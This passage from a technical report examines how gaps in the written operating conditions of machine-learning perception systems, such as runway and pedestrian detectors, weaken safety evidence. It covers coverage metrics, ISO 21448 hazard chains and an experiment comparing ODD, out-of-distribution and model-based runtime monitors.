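The score is mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses runways or reports something that is not in the test set's labels. On the test with only In ODD runways, the detector with the wider training seems clearly worse. This is largely an effect of the scoring, because a correctly located runway just outside the cone counts as a false detection if the labels omit it. When the labels include those runways, the detector with the wider training scores higher. A team whose test set ended at the written boundary would choose the narrowly trained detector and would not learn that it misses 43 percent of the runways just beyond that boundary.

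Some of those misses are intended, since the developers trained this detector to mark only In ODD runways. The experiment is also limited to geometry near the boundary, in computer-generated images with good weather, so the results do not show how either detector would behave in fog.

Another experiment in *LARD 2.0* is closer to the case of a missing parameter. It used Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator to render the same aircraft positions. The ODD does not specify ground texture or rendering style, so all five sets of images comply with it. Yet a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source. A developer who had only X-Plane would have used it for both training and testing, and would have seen good results. Training on all five sources gave the best average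 performance.

Road tests show another way a test set can hide a loss of performance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) evaluated a traffic-sign system on vehicle hardware. The mean average precision of the part that locates signs fell to 0.61 in rain and 0.57 on dark rural roads. In the dark, the part that identifies signs still did fairly well on the signs it received, but the locating part had missed many others. If the developers had tested only on cropped pictures of signs, they would have seen little of this problem, because somebody had already located the signs.

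### Why developers cannot collect every combination

Even a complete list of conditions leaves developers with far more combinations than they can collect. To count combinations, they first have to divide each continuous parameter into a finite number of ranges, or bins, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) explains. Ten parameters with five bins each can combine in

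5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

ways. The 12,212 training pictures in the LARD check could include at most one in 800 of them.

A common compromise is to cover every combination of a few parameters at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the number of combinations of t values that appear in the data, divided by the number of valid ones that could appear. With t = 2 this is pairwise coverage. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which gives

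45 × 25 = 1,125

value pairs. One picture has a value for every parameter, so it covers 45 value pairs at once. In principle a few dozen well-chosen pictures could cover them all.

This saving can leave combinations of three conditions out of the data. For example, the data might include pictures of a fully visible stop sign on a rainy night, a half-hidden sign on a dry night, and a half-hidden sign on a rainy day. These pictures cover every pair of difficulties among darkness, rain and a half-hidden sign, but none shows all three together. Such combinations can be serious. In a simulation, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that perception broke down severely when a tree partly covered a stop sign in extreme compound weather.

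*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90 percent of software failures. It also warns that a fault may depend on more parameters than the tests combine. The 90 percent figure may not apply to a trained network, which has no separate branches of code for separate conditions. One image per pair of values is also far too few to estimate a failure rate, and a pair counts as covered whether it occurs every day or once in ten years.

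A missing parameter distorts the coverage figure because the total number of combinations is calculated from the list of parameters. Suppose a dataset covers all 1,125 value pairs, and somebody then adds the state of the lens as an eleventh parameter with five bins, which raises the total to 55 × 25 = 1,375 pairs. If every picture has a clean lens, the dataset covers only 50 of the 250 new pairs, and coverage drops from 100 to about 85 percent even though the pictures are the same. The dataset can contain at most a fifth of the full eleven-way combinations.

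In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024), Sahu and Carlan used a related measure to help enlarge two test sets, one for recognising stop signs and the other for marking railway track. The measure requires a written ODD and labels for the conditions in each picture. Measured performance fell in both cases. Because they were deliberately looking for difficult pictures, the lower results are not estimates of the failure rate in service, but the original test sets had clearly missed some weaknesses. Developers have other ways to demonstrate coverage, but most also start from a list.

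### Equal scores, different models

Gaps in the data also make it uncertain which model training will produce. Many models can fit the same training set about equally well. They may score the same on the test set but still disagree on other pictures, which researchers call underspecification. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that, without a formal specification, a model may not learn what its designers intended.

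Cappi and colleagues noticed that people use black tyre marks to recognise a runway, perhaps without realising it, but not all runways are heavily marked. Suppose that all the runways in a training set and a test set have these marks. One detector relies on the painted stripes and another on the tyre marks, and each finds 98 percent of the test runways. On a newly resurfaced runway, only the detector that relies on the stripes works. Chance may decide which of the two the developers get, because training usually starts from random parameter values and runs through the pictures in random order. Programmers control this randomness with a number called a seed.

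D'Amour and colleagues established the problem in earlier experiments. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) summarises their three kinds of stress test: measuring performance on subgroups of the data, testing on data from a different distribution, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changes inappropriately. More recent work tries to allow for the effect. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because results vary between random seeds, more evidence is needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

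All three stress tests require somebody to think of the relevant subgroup, shift or feature. A tester can compare runways with and without tyre marks only after deciding that tyre marks are worth recording. Developers can partly avoid this requirement by training several models with different seeds and studying the pictures on which they disagree, because nobody has to name the condition in advance. The pictures still have to include the condition, and agreement between the models proves little, because several detectors trained without electric scooters could all label a scooter rider a pedestrian.

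## How a component's error becomes a system hazard

If a detector labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian, the car may still brake for the rider. The danger therefore depends on which errors occur in service and how the rest of the system responds to them, as well as on the error rate measured on test images.

### From a latent weakness to harm

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a causal chain from a flaw in a learned component to an unsafe action. Limitations in the training data or the model's design create an insufficiency, a weakness that stays latent until certain inputs trigger a wrong output. Post-processing may suppress or correct that output, for example by checking its plausibility. If it does not compensate well enough, the system can take an unsafe action. Burton adapted the chain from an established account of how hardware and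 software faults spread.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, defines most of the vocabulary for these links. The terms also apply to a hypothetical failure of the runway detector.

| Link in the chain | Term in ISO 21448 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Latent weakness | Functional insufficiency | The detector handles blurred pictures badly |
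| Circumstance that exposes it | Triggering condition | Moisture on the lens blurs the picture |
| Wrong output | Output insufficiency | The detector draws its box around a taxiway |
| Failed compensation | No single term | The positioning software accepts the box |
| Hazardous action | Hazardous behaviour | The aircraft lines up with the taxiway |
| Harm | Harm | The crew notice too late, and the aircraft hits another one |

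Functional insufficiencies are either insufficiencies of specification or performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's examples include a cruise control with an incomplete specification of following distance, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that misses obstacles, so the vehicle fails to brake.

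The error in the taxiway example could come from an insufficient specification, if the ODD does not mention the lens, or from insufficient detector performance, if the ODD includes blur and the detector still fails. The picture and the misplaced box would be identical in both cases.

Neither kind requires a broken part. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults that make a system deviate from its intended function, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption fails. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the ISO 21448 method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

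Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard defines a hazard in terms of hazardous behaviour but never defines hazardous behaviour. Its figures explain that term through insufficiencies and triggering conditions, whose own definitions refer back to it. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm and defining each earlier link in the causal chain by what it can lead to. This circularity matters in practice because German rules accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

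The group also discusses occurrence, a factor that ISO 21448 adds to the usual assessment of risk. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm (exposure), and by how well people can avoid that harm (controllability). Occurrence is the probability of meeting the triggering condition. In one of the group's examples, a plate of ice lies on top of a lorry. The car behind cannot observe the load properly, so it does not increase its distance. If the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre that the designers specified is inadequate. Occurrence here is the chance of meeting such a lorry. Designers who never thought of ice on lorries have no estimate of that chance, and leaving the factor out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

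### Accurate outputs can also be dangerous

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) argue in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that a component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. They compare an output with the true or optimal value, with the requirement, and with a safety threshold derived from the whole system. An output can be very close to the true value and still violate the safety threshold.

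They also distinguish expected performance, which resembles what the developers saw during validation, from unexpected performance. They combine this distinction with accuracy to define four "hazard contribution modes".

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping component correctly measures the distance to lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete | On an ordinary road, sensor errors that nobody allowed for make the lane edges seem farther away than they are |
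| **Unexpected** | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

Comparing outputs with the truth can reveal the errors in the right-hand column but not the problems in the left-hand column. The component that follows obsolete markings would pass such a test while the car drifted into the next lane. The road might even be within the ODD if the ODD requires only visible lane markings.

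Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training objectives and tests. For unexpected performance, which reflects misconceptions about the environment or the system, they would rely more on detection during operation and on the system's architecture. The boundary between the two is unclear. The developers in the lane example had not considered obsolete markings, so one could equally call the result unexpected. Smith and colleagues offer the scheme as a guide for analysis and report no data on how often each mode occurs.

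### What the surrounding system has to do

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* relies on the surrounding system for much of the safety. Before training begins, safety engineers decide which system-level requirements the component must meet. They can demand less of the component if a part without machine learning provides redundancy, or if a person checks the component's output. If a person does the checking, the engineers have to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

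Once the model is ready to install, engineers predict what errors it could make and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They must design the system to stay acceptably safe when these errors occur. They must also monitor the key assumptions behind the model while it operates. For example, if developers assumed that a pedestrian detector would work only in daylight, the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Finally, engineers test the integrated system in a defined set of operational scenarios and justify why these represent real use.

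In one of the guidance's examples, a system decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several camera frames. Suppose the detector is right on 80 percent of frames and the system uses five. If errors in different frames are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

This is a useful gain, but a dirty lens affects all five frames. If the frames are all right or all wrong together, voting does not improve accuracy. Voting can even make accuracy worse. If an unlisted condition reduces the detector's accuracy to 30 percent per frame, a majority of five independent frames is right only about 16 percent of the time. Burton notes that post-processing may filter out sporadic errors, while consecutive errors are harder to detect. A specification gap will often produce consecutive errors because conditions such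 as fog, dirt or roadworks last for many frames.

A more basic limit is that the guidance asks the system to tolerate *predicted* errors. Engineers predict these from testing and verification, so if the tests follow an incomplete ODD, the log is likely to have the same omission.

The guidance requires a justification that the log is sufficient, and some of the trials it suggests depend less on the list of conditions. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs in its real environment while an established one remains in use. In another trial, a hospital uses a system for diagnosing retinal disease for six months, and clinicians can override its advice. Such trials include unlisted conditions, but only those that occur during the trial.

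### The central argument, premise by premise

The case for treating specification gaps as a safety problem has four premises:

1. The safety evidence holds for the written ODD.
2. Good behaviour there does not imply good behaviour under other conditions.
3. In operation, the system meets conditions that the written ODD does not cover.
4. Downstream parts of the system fail to catch some of the resulting errors.

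If all four are true, the system can be more dangerous than its safety evidence suggests.

Burton's "safety contract" helps to test the premise about evidence. In slightly simplified notation, the contract is

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

This means that for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating domain, the system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. Nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, so developers sample inputs that satisfy A and estimate how often G holds. As in the cats and dogs example, the estimate depends on the mixture of inputs. Burton concedes that nobody can characterise that mixture perfectly for automated driving, so the evidence is approximate even inside the written ODD.

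A missing parameter weakens premise 1 further. When a cargo aircraft takes off at Mach 0.45, its speed violates the take-off component's written limit, so the contract guarantees nothing. But a picture taken through a wet lens satisfies every assumption in the runway detector's list, because none of them mentions the lens. The contract therefore guarantees a correct output for that picture, even though no test used a similar one. The other premises must cover conditions missing from the list as well as values beyond its limits. Burton notes that a safety case also needs an argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but he does not develop one.

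Premise 2 follows from logic, since a statement about inputs that satisfy A implies nothing about inputs that don't. For example, a test sample without wet lenses can't show how the model handles them. The premise doesn't imply that the model will fail on such inputs. The National Academies committee explains that safety depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This gives developers some reason to trust a model near its training data, but much less reason to trust it far from that data.

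Premise 3, that operation goes beyond the list, depends on the setting. An industrial robot may have a fairly predictable environment. Many other applications are in what the committee calls "open worlds", where any system will encounter something novel, such as a new kind of vehicle or disease, even inside its operating domain. Users can also take a system outside its ODD. ISO classifies switching on an automated driving system outside the ODD stated in the user manual as misuse and as a potential triggering condition, whether or not the car has a mechanism to prevent it. Accidents and recalls are more direct evidence for this premise.

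Premise 4 varies most between systems. Burton uses "diagnostic coverage" for the share of errors that operation-time measures detect, and wants engineers to justify it separately for each class of error. In his sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, he lists no operation-time measure for misclassifications caused by under-specification. For missed pedestrians with the same cause, he lists a comparison with other sensor data. In both cases the design-time measure is a balanced training set, and the metric is coverage of the ODD model, which cannot reveal a gap in the ODD itself. When nobody has identified a class of error, its diagnostic coverage is unknown, and engineers cannot rely on it in a safety case even if it happens to be high.

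### How a rare condition can dominate the risk

An invented example shows how the premises combine. It adds a fallback to the earlier formula for the failure rate in service, in which p is the share of encounters in listed conditions, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in listed and unlisted ones. If the fallback catches shares c₁ and c₂ of those errors, the rate of errors that get past it is

p × e₁ × (1 − c₁) + (1 − p) × e₂ × (1 − c₂).

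Suppose 99.9 percent of encounters take place in listed conditions, where the component makes one error in 100,000 encounters. The other 0.1 percent take place in unlisted conditions, where it makes one in 100. In a million encounters, it makes 999,000 / 100,000 ≈ 10 errors in listed conditions and 1,000 / 100 = 10 in unlisted ones, so about half of all errors occur in unlisted conditions.

Now suppose the fallback catches 90 percent of the errors in listed conditions, because engineers designed it for those conditions, but only 10 percent of the errors in unlisted ones. About one error in listed conditions and nine in unlisted conditions remain, so unlisted conditions cause about 90 percent of the remaining errors. A developer who tested the component and the fallback only in listed conditions would expect one remaining error per million encounters, when the true figure is ten.

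In this example the fallback is worth having because it halves the total from 20 errors to ten. But it also makes tests in listed conditions more misleading. They would understate the true error rate about twofold without the fallback but understate it tenfold with it, because the fallback mostly removes errors that engineers anticipated. Further work on the listed conditions would achieve little, since even a component that never failed in them would lower the total only from ten to nine.

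The tenfold figure depends on the invented numbers, as the following variations show.

| Change to the example | Listed errors left per million | Unlisted errors left per million | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10 times |
| The fallback catches 90% of both kinds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Unlisted conditions are ten times rarer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| The component errs once in 100,000 in all conditions | 1.0 | 0.01 | Almost none |

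A developer would not easily notice the problem in a modest trial. In 100,000 ordinary encounters, the component would make about two errors where tests had predicted one, and chance could easily explain the difference. The calculation counts errors that get past the fallback, and whether such an error causes harm depends on the situation and on whether somebody can intervene.

### Components rated as not safety-relevant

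Engineers may never examine these risks for a component they regard as harmless. ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and controllability to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Low-risk combinations receive the label QM (quality management) instead, which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, argue that components with a QM label can still cause hazards. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, though they must still supervise the car. A perception module checks whether the car is inside the feature's ODD. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the system mistakes that road for the motorway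 and offers the feature. The driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

The group rated this hazard as severe but probably survivable (S2), low in exposure (E2) and normally controllable (C2), which gives QM. Its stated reason is that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only inside the ODD. ISO 21448 still requires a further assessment of residual risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

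The rating depends heavily on the driver's ability to control the hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues note that drivers may not know the ODD conditions for safe activation. If the hazard moved up one controllability class, to "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3), its rating in the same table would rise from QM to ASIL A.

The written ODD in this example may be complete, but the car operates outside it because a learned component wrongly indicates that the conditions are met. Premise 3 can therefore hold even without a specification gap. The National Academies committee likewise warns that detectors that check the operating domain will make errors of their own if they rely on machine learning.

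The example is a desk analysis, and the group assumes for discussion that the residual risk is unacceptable. Their proposed requirements also rely heavily on the rest of the system. The module may make up to one false classification in ten hours, or one every 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Elsewhere the paper gives an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Meeting both figures requires that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications lead to an undesired event. Still, the example supports the group's main point that a QM label is a poor reason to skip the analysis.

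### Conventional software has specification gaps too

These problems are largely not specific to machine learning. Cruise control with an incompletely specified following distance may contain no learned component. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the same vocabulary to a trajectory planner based on model predictive control, a conventional method that calculates a path from equations of motion. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their modes apply to any software whose effects are hard to specify in advance. Putze and colleagues attribute the growing interest in SOTIF to higher levels of automation in open traffic.

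Learned components nevertheless make gaps harder to find. An engineer can read a conventional component's list of supported road signs and notice that one is missing, but finding the same omission in a million training photographs is much harder. Engineers can also program a conventional sign reader to return "unknown" when nothing on its list matches, while a simple classifier trained only to choose among known signs will choose one even when the sign is not among them. Gaps are probably also more common in learned components, since engineers often use them when they cannot write a full specification.

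### The model may generalise, or the architecture may contain the error

Another objection is that a model may work well in conditions nobody listed. The runway experiments described earlier partly support this, because the detector did almost as well outside the approach cone as inside it. But the strongest defocus blur roughly tripled its error rate. Generalisation therefore varies greatly between conditions, and the researchers found this only by choosing conditions and testing them. Without such tests, developers have no evidence that a model will work in a condition they overlooked, even if it would.

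A sound architecture is a stronger answer because some safeguards work regardless of what caused the error. For example, a landing system could compare the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation and reject a large disagreement, whether it came from blur, unusual paint or an unforeseen cause. Smith and colleagues recommend similar measures, including monitors for outputs that violate safety bounds and redundant implementations that differ enough to expose each other's errors. The National Academies committee suggests that a car slow down when its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. In the calculation above, safeguards like these could raise c₂ from 10 to 90 percent and reduce the understatement from tenfold to twofold.

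Some errors would still get through. Slowing down for an unidentified object helps only if the vision system reports low confidence, and a model can misclassify an object with high confidence. Comparing two sensors will not reveal an error if both follow the same obsolete lane markings.

A function and its safeguard can also share a weakness. ISO describes a motorway assistant with one insufficiency in its road sensing and another in the camera that watches the driver. Harm requires a triggering condition for each insufficiency and an inattentive driver. Low sun could dazzle both cameras at once, which makes this coincidence more likely than it sounds. If the ODD for each camera omits low sun, the same oversight can disable both the function and its safeguard.

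Engineers can test part of the architecture without knowing which condition is missing from the specification, by feeding deliberately misplaced runway boxes to the positioning software and counting how many it rejects. The count gives a useful estimate of c₂ only if the artificial errors resemble those that unlisted conditions would produce.

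## Why runtime monitors miss errors caused by specification gaps

A runtime monitor can also reject a misplaced runway box before the positioning software uses it. In conventional systems, engineers derive a monitor's rules from a safety analysis and often give it an independent source of information, such as a second sensor. Dario and colleagues explain that this is hard for a vision component because no straightforward alternative to a neural network can do the same task as a cross-check, and a rule about the value of a single neuron would be meaningless to a safety engineer. Monitors for learned components therefore mostly rely on the written ODD, the training data and the model itself. A gap in the specification may have affected all three.

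### Checking the written conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements of the operating conditions with the written limits and rejects the input if any value lies outside them. In the runway case, satellite navigation would supply the aircraft's position and inertial sensors its attitude. The monitor would compare these six values with the approach cone before the model runs, without using the picture. Because the monitor's rules are explicit, engineers can verify it much as they verify ordinary software.

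A monitor can check a condition only if the ODD lists it and a sensor measures it. For example, the runway detector's ODD requires clear weather, but the dataset holds no weather data, so Dario and colleagues could not monitor this condition. Their monitor checked only the approach cone and would have accepted a runway in thick fog. A real aircraft could carry a visibility sensor, but engineers would first have to define "clear" as a numerical visibility threshold.

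If a condition was never listed, as with the wet lens, nobody looks for a sensor to detect it, and the monitor accepts the image. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes operational design domains (ODDs) as necessarily approximations of real conditions. An ODD monitor can only check conditions against that approximation.

### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

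An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares each input with the training data and rejects it if the two differ too much. Because it doesn't need a list of operating conditions, it is the natural safeguard against conditions missing from the specification, which will often be missing from the training data too.

The difficulty is deciding what to compare. Dario and colleagues reduced each picture to four numbers: its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range, to each number's values in the training data and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent. The monitor rejects a new picture if any of its four numbers falls within those extremes.

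A picture can be new in ways that these numbers do not capture. For example, a runway without painted stripes may be as bright as one with stripes. Checking each number separately can also miss unusual combinations. Suppose that bright training pictures always contain many edges and dark ones few. A bright picture with few edges would then be unlike anything in the training set, but each of its numbers would look ordinary. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) found a related problem in a resource-management model with eight inputs. The cases in which the model failed differed systematically from the training data on all eight inputs, but no single input was enough to detect failure. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that some methods combine several dimensions, and say they chose the simple one to illustrate the principle.

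A monitor that checks one picture at a time may also miss slow change. If the lens gets slightly dirtier every week, every picture may still be within the monitor's limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore recommends monitoring the data over several time scales. The lights in a robot's warehouse can fail instantly, while the plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks.

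### Checking the model for signs of failure

An OMS monitor works after the model has at least partly processed the input. It compares the model's internal values or output with what is normal for correct predictions and rejects anything that does not fit. Some OMS monitors use the model's own confidence score or a separate estimate of its uncertainty. Others check consistency, for example whether an object vanishes and reappears between frames.

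Dario and colleagues used a method called box abstraction. They ran the trained detector on its training pictures and, for each correct detection, stored the values in the layer just before the output. They grouped these sets of values and recorded the ranges each group covered. A group's ranges form a "box", which is unrelated to the box drawn around the runway. During operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

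By Dario and colleagues' definitions, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors because they read the model's internal values. An alarm could result from an unusual image or from a model error on an ordinary one, and it doesn't indicate which.

This kind of monitor misses errors that occur while the model's internal values look normal. If a taxiway looks enough like a runway, the detector may produce the same internal values for both, and the monitor will accept the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter check, based on EASA's distinction between monitoring a model's input, its output and its "situation representation", the model's internal description of the scene. Researchers first identify the internal features on which the model's position estimate depends. If those features are absent, the monitor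 discards the estimate, even if the model's confidence is high. This could catch an estimate produced without any evidence of a runway, but it would miss a wrong estimate if the features were present. The paper also uses "out-of-model-scope" for what its check is meant to detect, so the term now has two meanings in research on landing systems. This report uses the older meaning, which concerns whether the output is correct.

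### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

That older meaning comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model f as

D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)},

where X contains all possible inputs and Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. A perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside this set. A perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly the inputs that do not come from the training distribution, whatever the model makes of them. It therefore throws away correct answers to unfamiliar inputs and lets through wrong answers to familiar ones.

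Guérin and colleagues also doubt that "unfamiliar" has a clear meaning. They brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38 percent. Nothing in the pictures determines at which step they become out-of-distribution (OOD). It is much easier to determine whether the classifier is right about a given photograph, if someone has labelled it.

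The group tested two networks on 27 collections of OOD pictures to measure how much the distinction matters. The collections contained new kinds of object, changed conditions such as blur, or deliberate attacks on the network. The researchers knew which pictures were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor. Even for new kinds of object, where every OOD picture must produce an error, the monitor caught less than 93 percent of all errors in the median case. It did worse on the other collections, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

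These percentages depend on how many OOD pictures the test contains, and the result in service could be much worse. In an invented example, a model is wrong on 5 percent of familiar pictures and on every unfamiliar one. If half the test pictures are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD monitor misses

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5 percent

of the errors. If only 1 percent of the pictures in service are unfamiliar, it misses

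0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83 percent.

Real monitors are also unreliable at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal values for the two were much alike. A standard monitor based on those values scored 0.537 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In tests with larger networks, using only the most informative internal features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features differed from one set of unfamiliar pictures to the next, and the researchers could choose them only because they already had those pictures. A developer who has overlooked a condition cannot choose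 features this way, because they have no pictures of it.

Li and colleagues want detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs, whereas Guérin and colleagues think that this is the wrong goal for safety. In practice, a monitor can fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar, and detecting it would still not show whether the output is wrong. Monitors can also raise false alarms. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), some methods for detecting changes in the data also respond to changes that do not harm the model.

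Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's rejection threshold, uses the same standard. Guérin and colleagues also recommend fitting a monitor only to training images that the model gets right. This raised the share of errors that one box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues used the same technique for their OMS monitor.

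### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on one runway detector, YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of a common object detector, fast enough for real-time use. They further trained a pretrained model for 20 passes through 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 pictures of five other runways. All these pictures were taken from inside the approach cone. The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways, and some of these pictures were taken from outside the cone.

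Each picture had to pass the ODD monitor and then the OOD monitor before the detector processed it. The OMS monitor then checked the detector's results. Under the strict standard, a box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together. Most applications require 50 percent.

They scored each monitor with three measures, adapted from earlier work by Guérin and others. For a test set of n pictures, where yᵢ is the right answer for picture xᵢ and m_f(xᵢ) is 1 if the monitor rejects the picture and 0 if it accepts it, these are

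Safety gain: SG = (1/n) Σᵢ {1 if f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m_f(xᵢ) = 1; 0 otherwise} = TP/n

Residual hazard: RH = (1/n) Σᵢ {1 if f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m_f(xᵢ) = 0; 0 otherwise} = FN/n

Availability cost: AC = (1/n) Σᵢ {1 if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m_f(xᵢ) = 1; 0 otherwise} = FP/n

TP, FN and FP are the monitor's true positives, false negatives and false positives. Safety gain is the share of all pictures on which the detector was wrong and the monitor caught the error. Residual hazard is the share on which the monitor missed the detector's error, and availability cost is the share of good results thrown away. The measures make sense only together, because a monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard but throws away every good result.

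The table shows the results on the ordinary test pictures. The last column is calculated as SG / (SG + AC).

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detector wrong, among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.202 | 0.0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
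| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Using all three monitors cuts the residual hazard by about half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the monitors' separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

The last column suggests a less favourable reading, because the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors. The detector was wrong on 20 percent of all pictures and on only 21 or 22 percent of those that these two monitors rejected. Two programs that rejected pictures at random, at the same rates and independently of each other, would have had a combined safety gain of 0.072, compared with the monitors' measured gain of 0.074. The OMS monitor was much more selective but caught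 only one error in five. All three monitors together rejected 41 percent of the pictures to catch 48 percent of the errors, and the detector was still wrong on almost 18 percent of the pictures they accepted.

This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the detector within the conditions for which there is safety evidence. It should reject a picture from outside the cone even if the detector is right. The experiment also evaluates each picture separately, but a real landing system receives many pictures in quick succession, so it could tolerate scattered rejections better than a long run of them.

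### What happened under conditions outside the list

The researchers then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, which gave 15 altered versions of the test set. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor's output would not have changed. The researchers therefore tested only the other two monitors. The figures below are percentages of all images, and each group of three gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

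| Degradation | Strength | Detector wrong, no monitor | OOD (SG / RH / AC) | OMS (SG / RH / AC) | OOD + OMS (SG / RH / AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 28.1 | 23.8 / 4.3 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 21.5 / 8.5 | 24.8 / 3.3 / 58.9 |
| | 2 | 45.1 | 44.6 / 0.5 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 32.3 / 9.0 | 44.7 / 0.5 / 53.9 |
| | 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 / 0.0 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 40.1 / 9.8 | 60.5 / 0.0 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur | 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 / 17.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 19.2 / 8.2 | 10.5 / 14.1 / 31.7 |
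| | 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 32.7 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 |
| | 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 / 0.0 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 48.6 / 15.4 | 61.6 / 0.0 / 38.4 |
| Fog | 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 / 15.3 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 19.2 / 7.6 | 11.5 / 12.6 / 35.1 |
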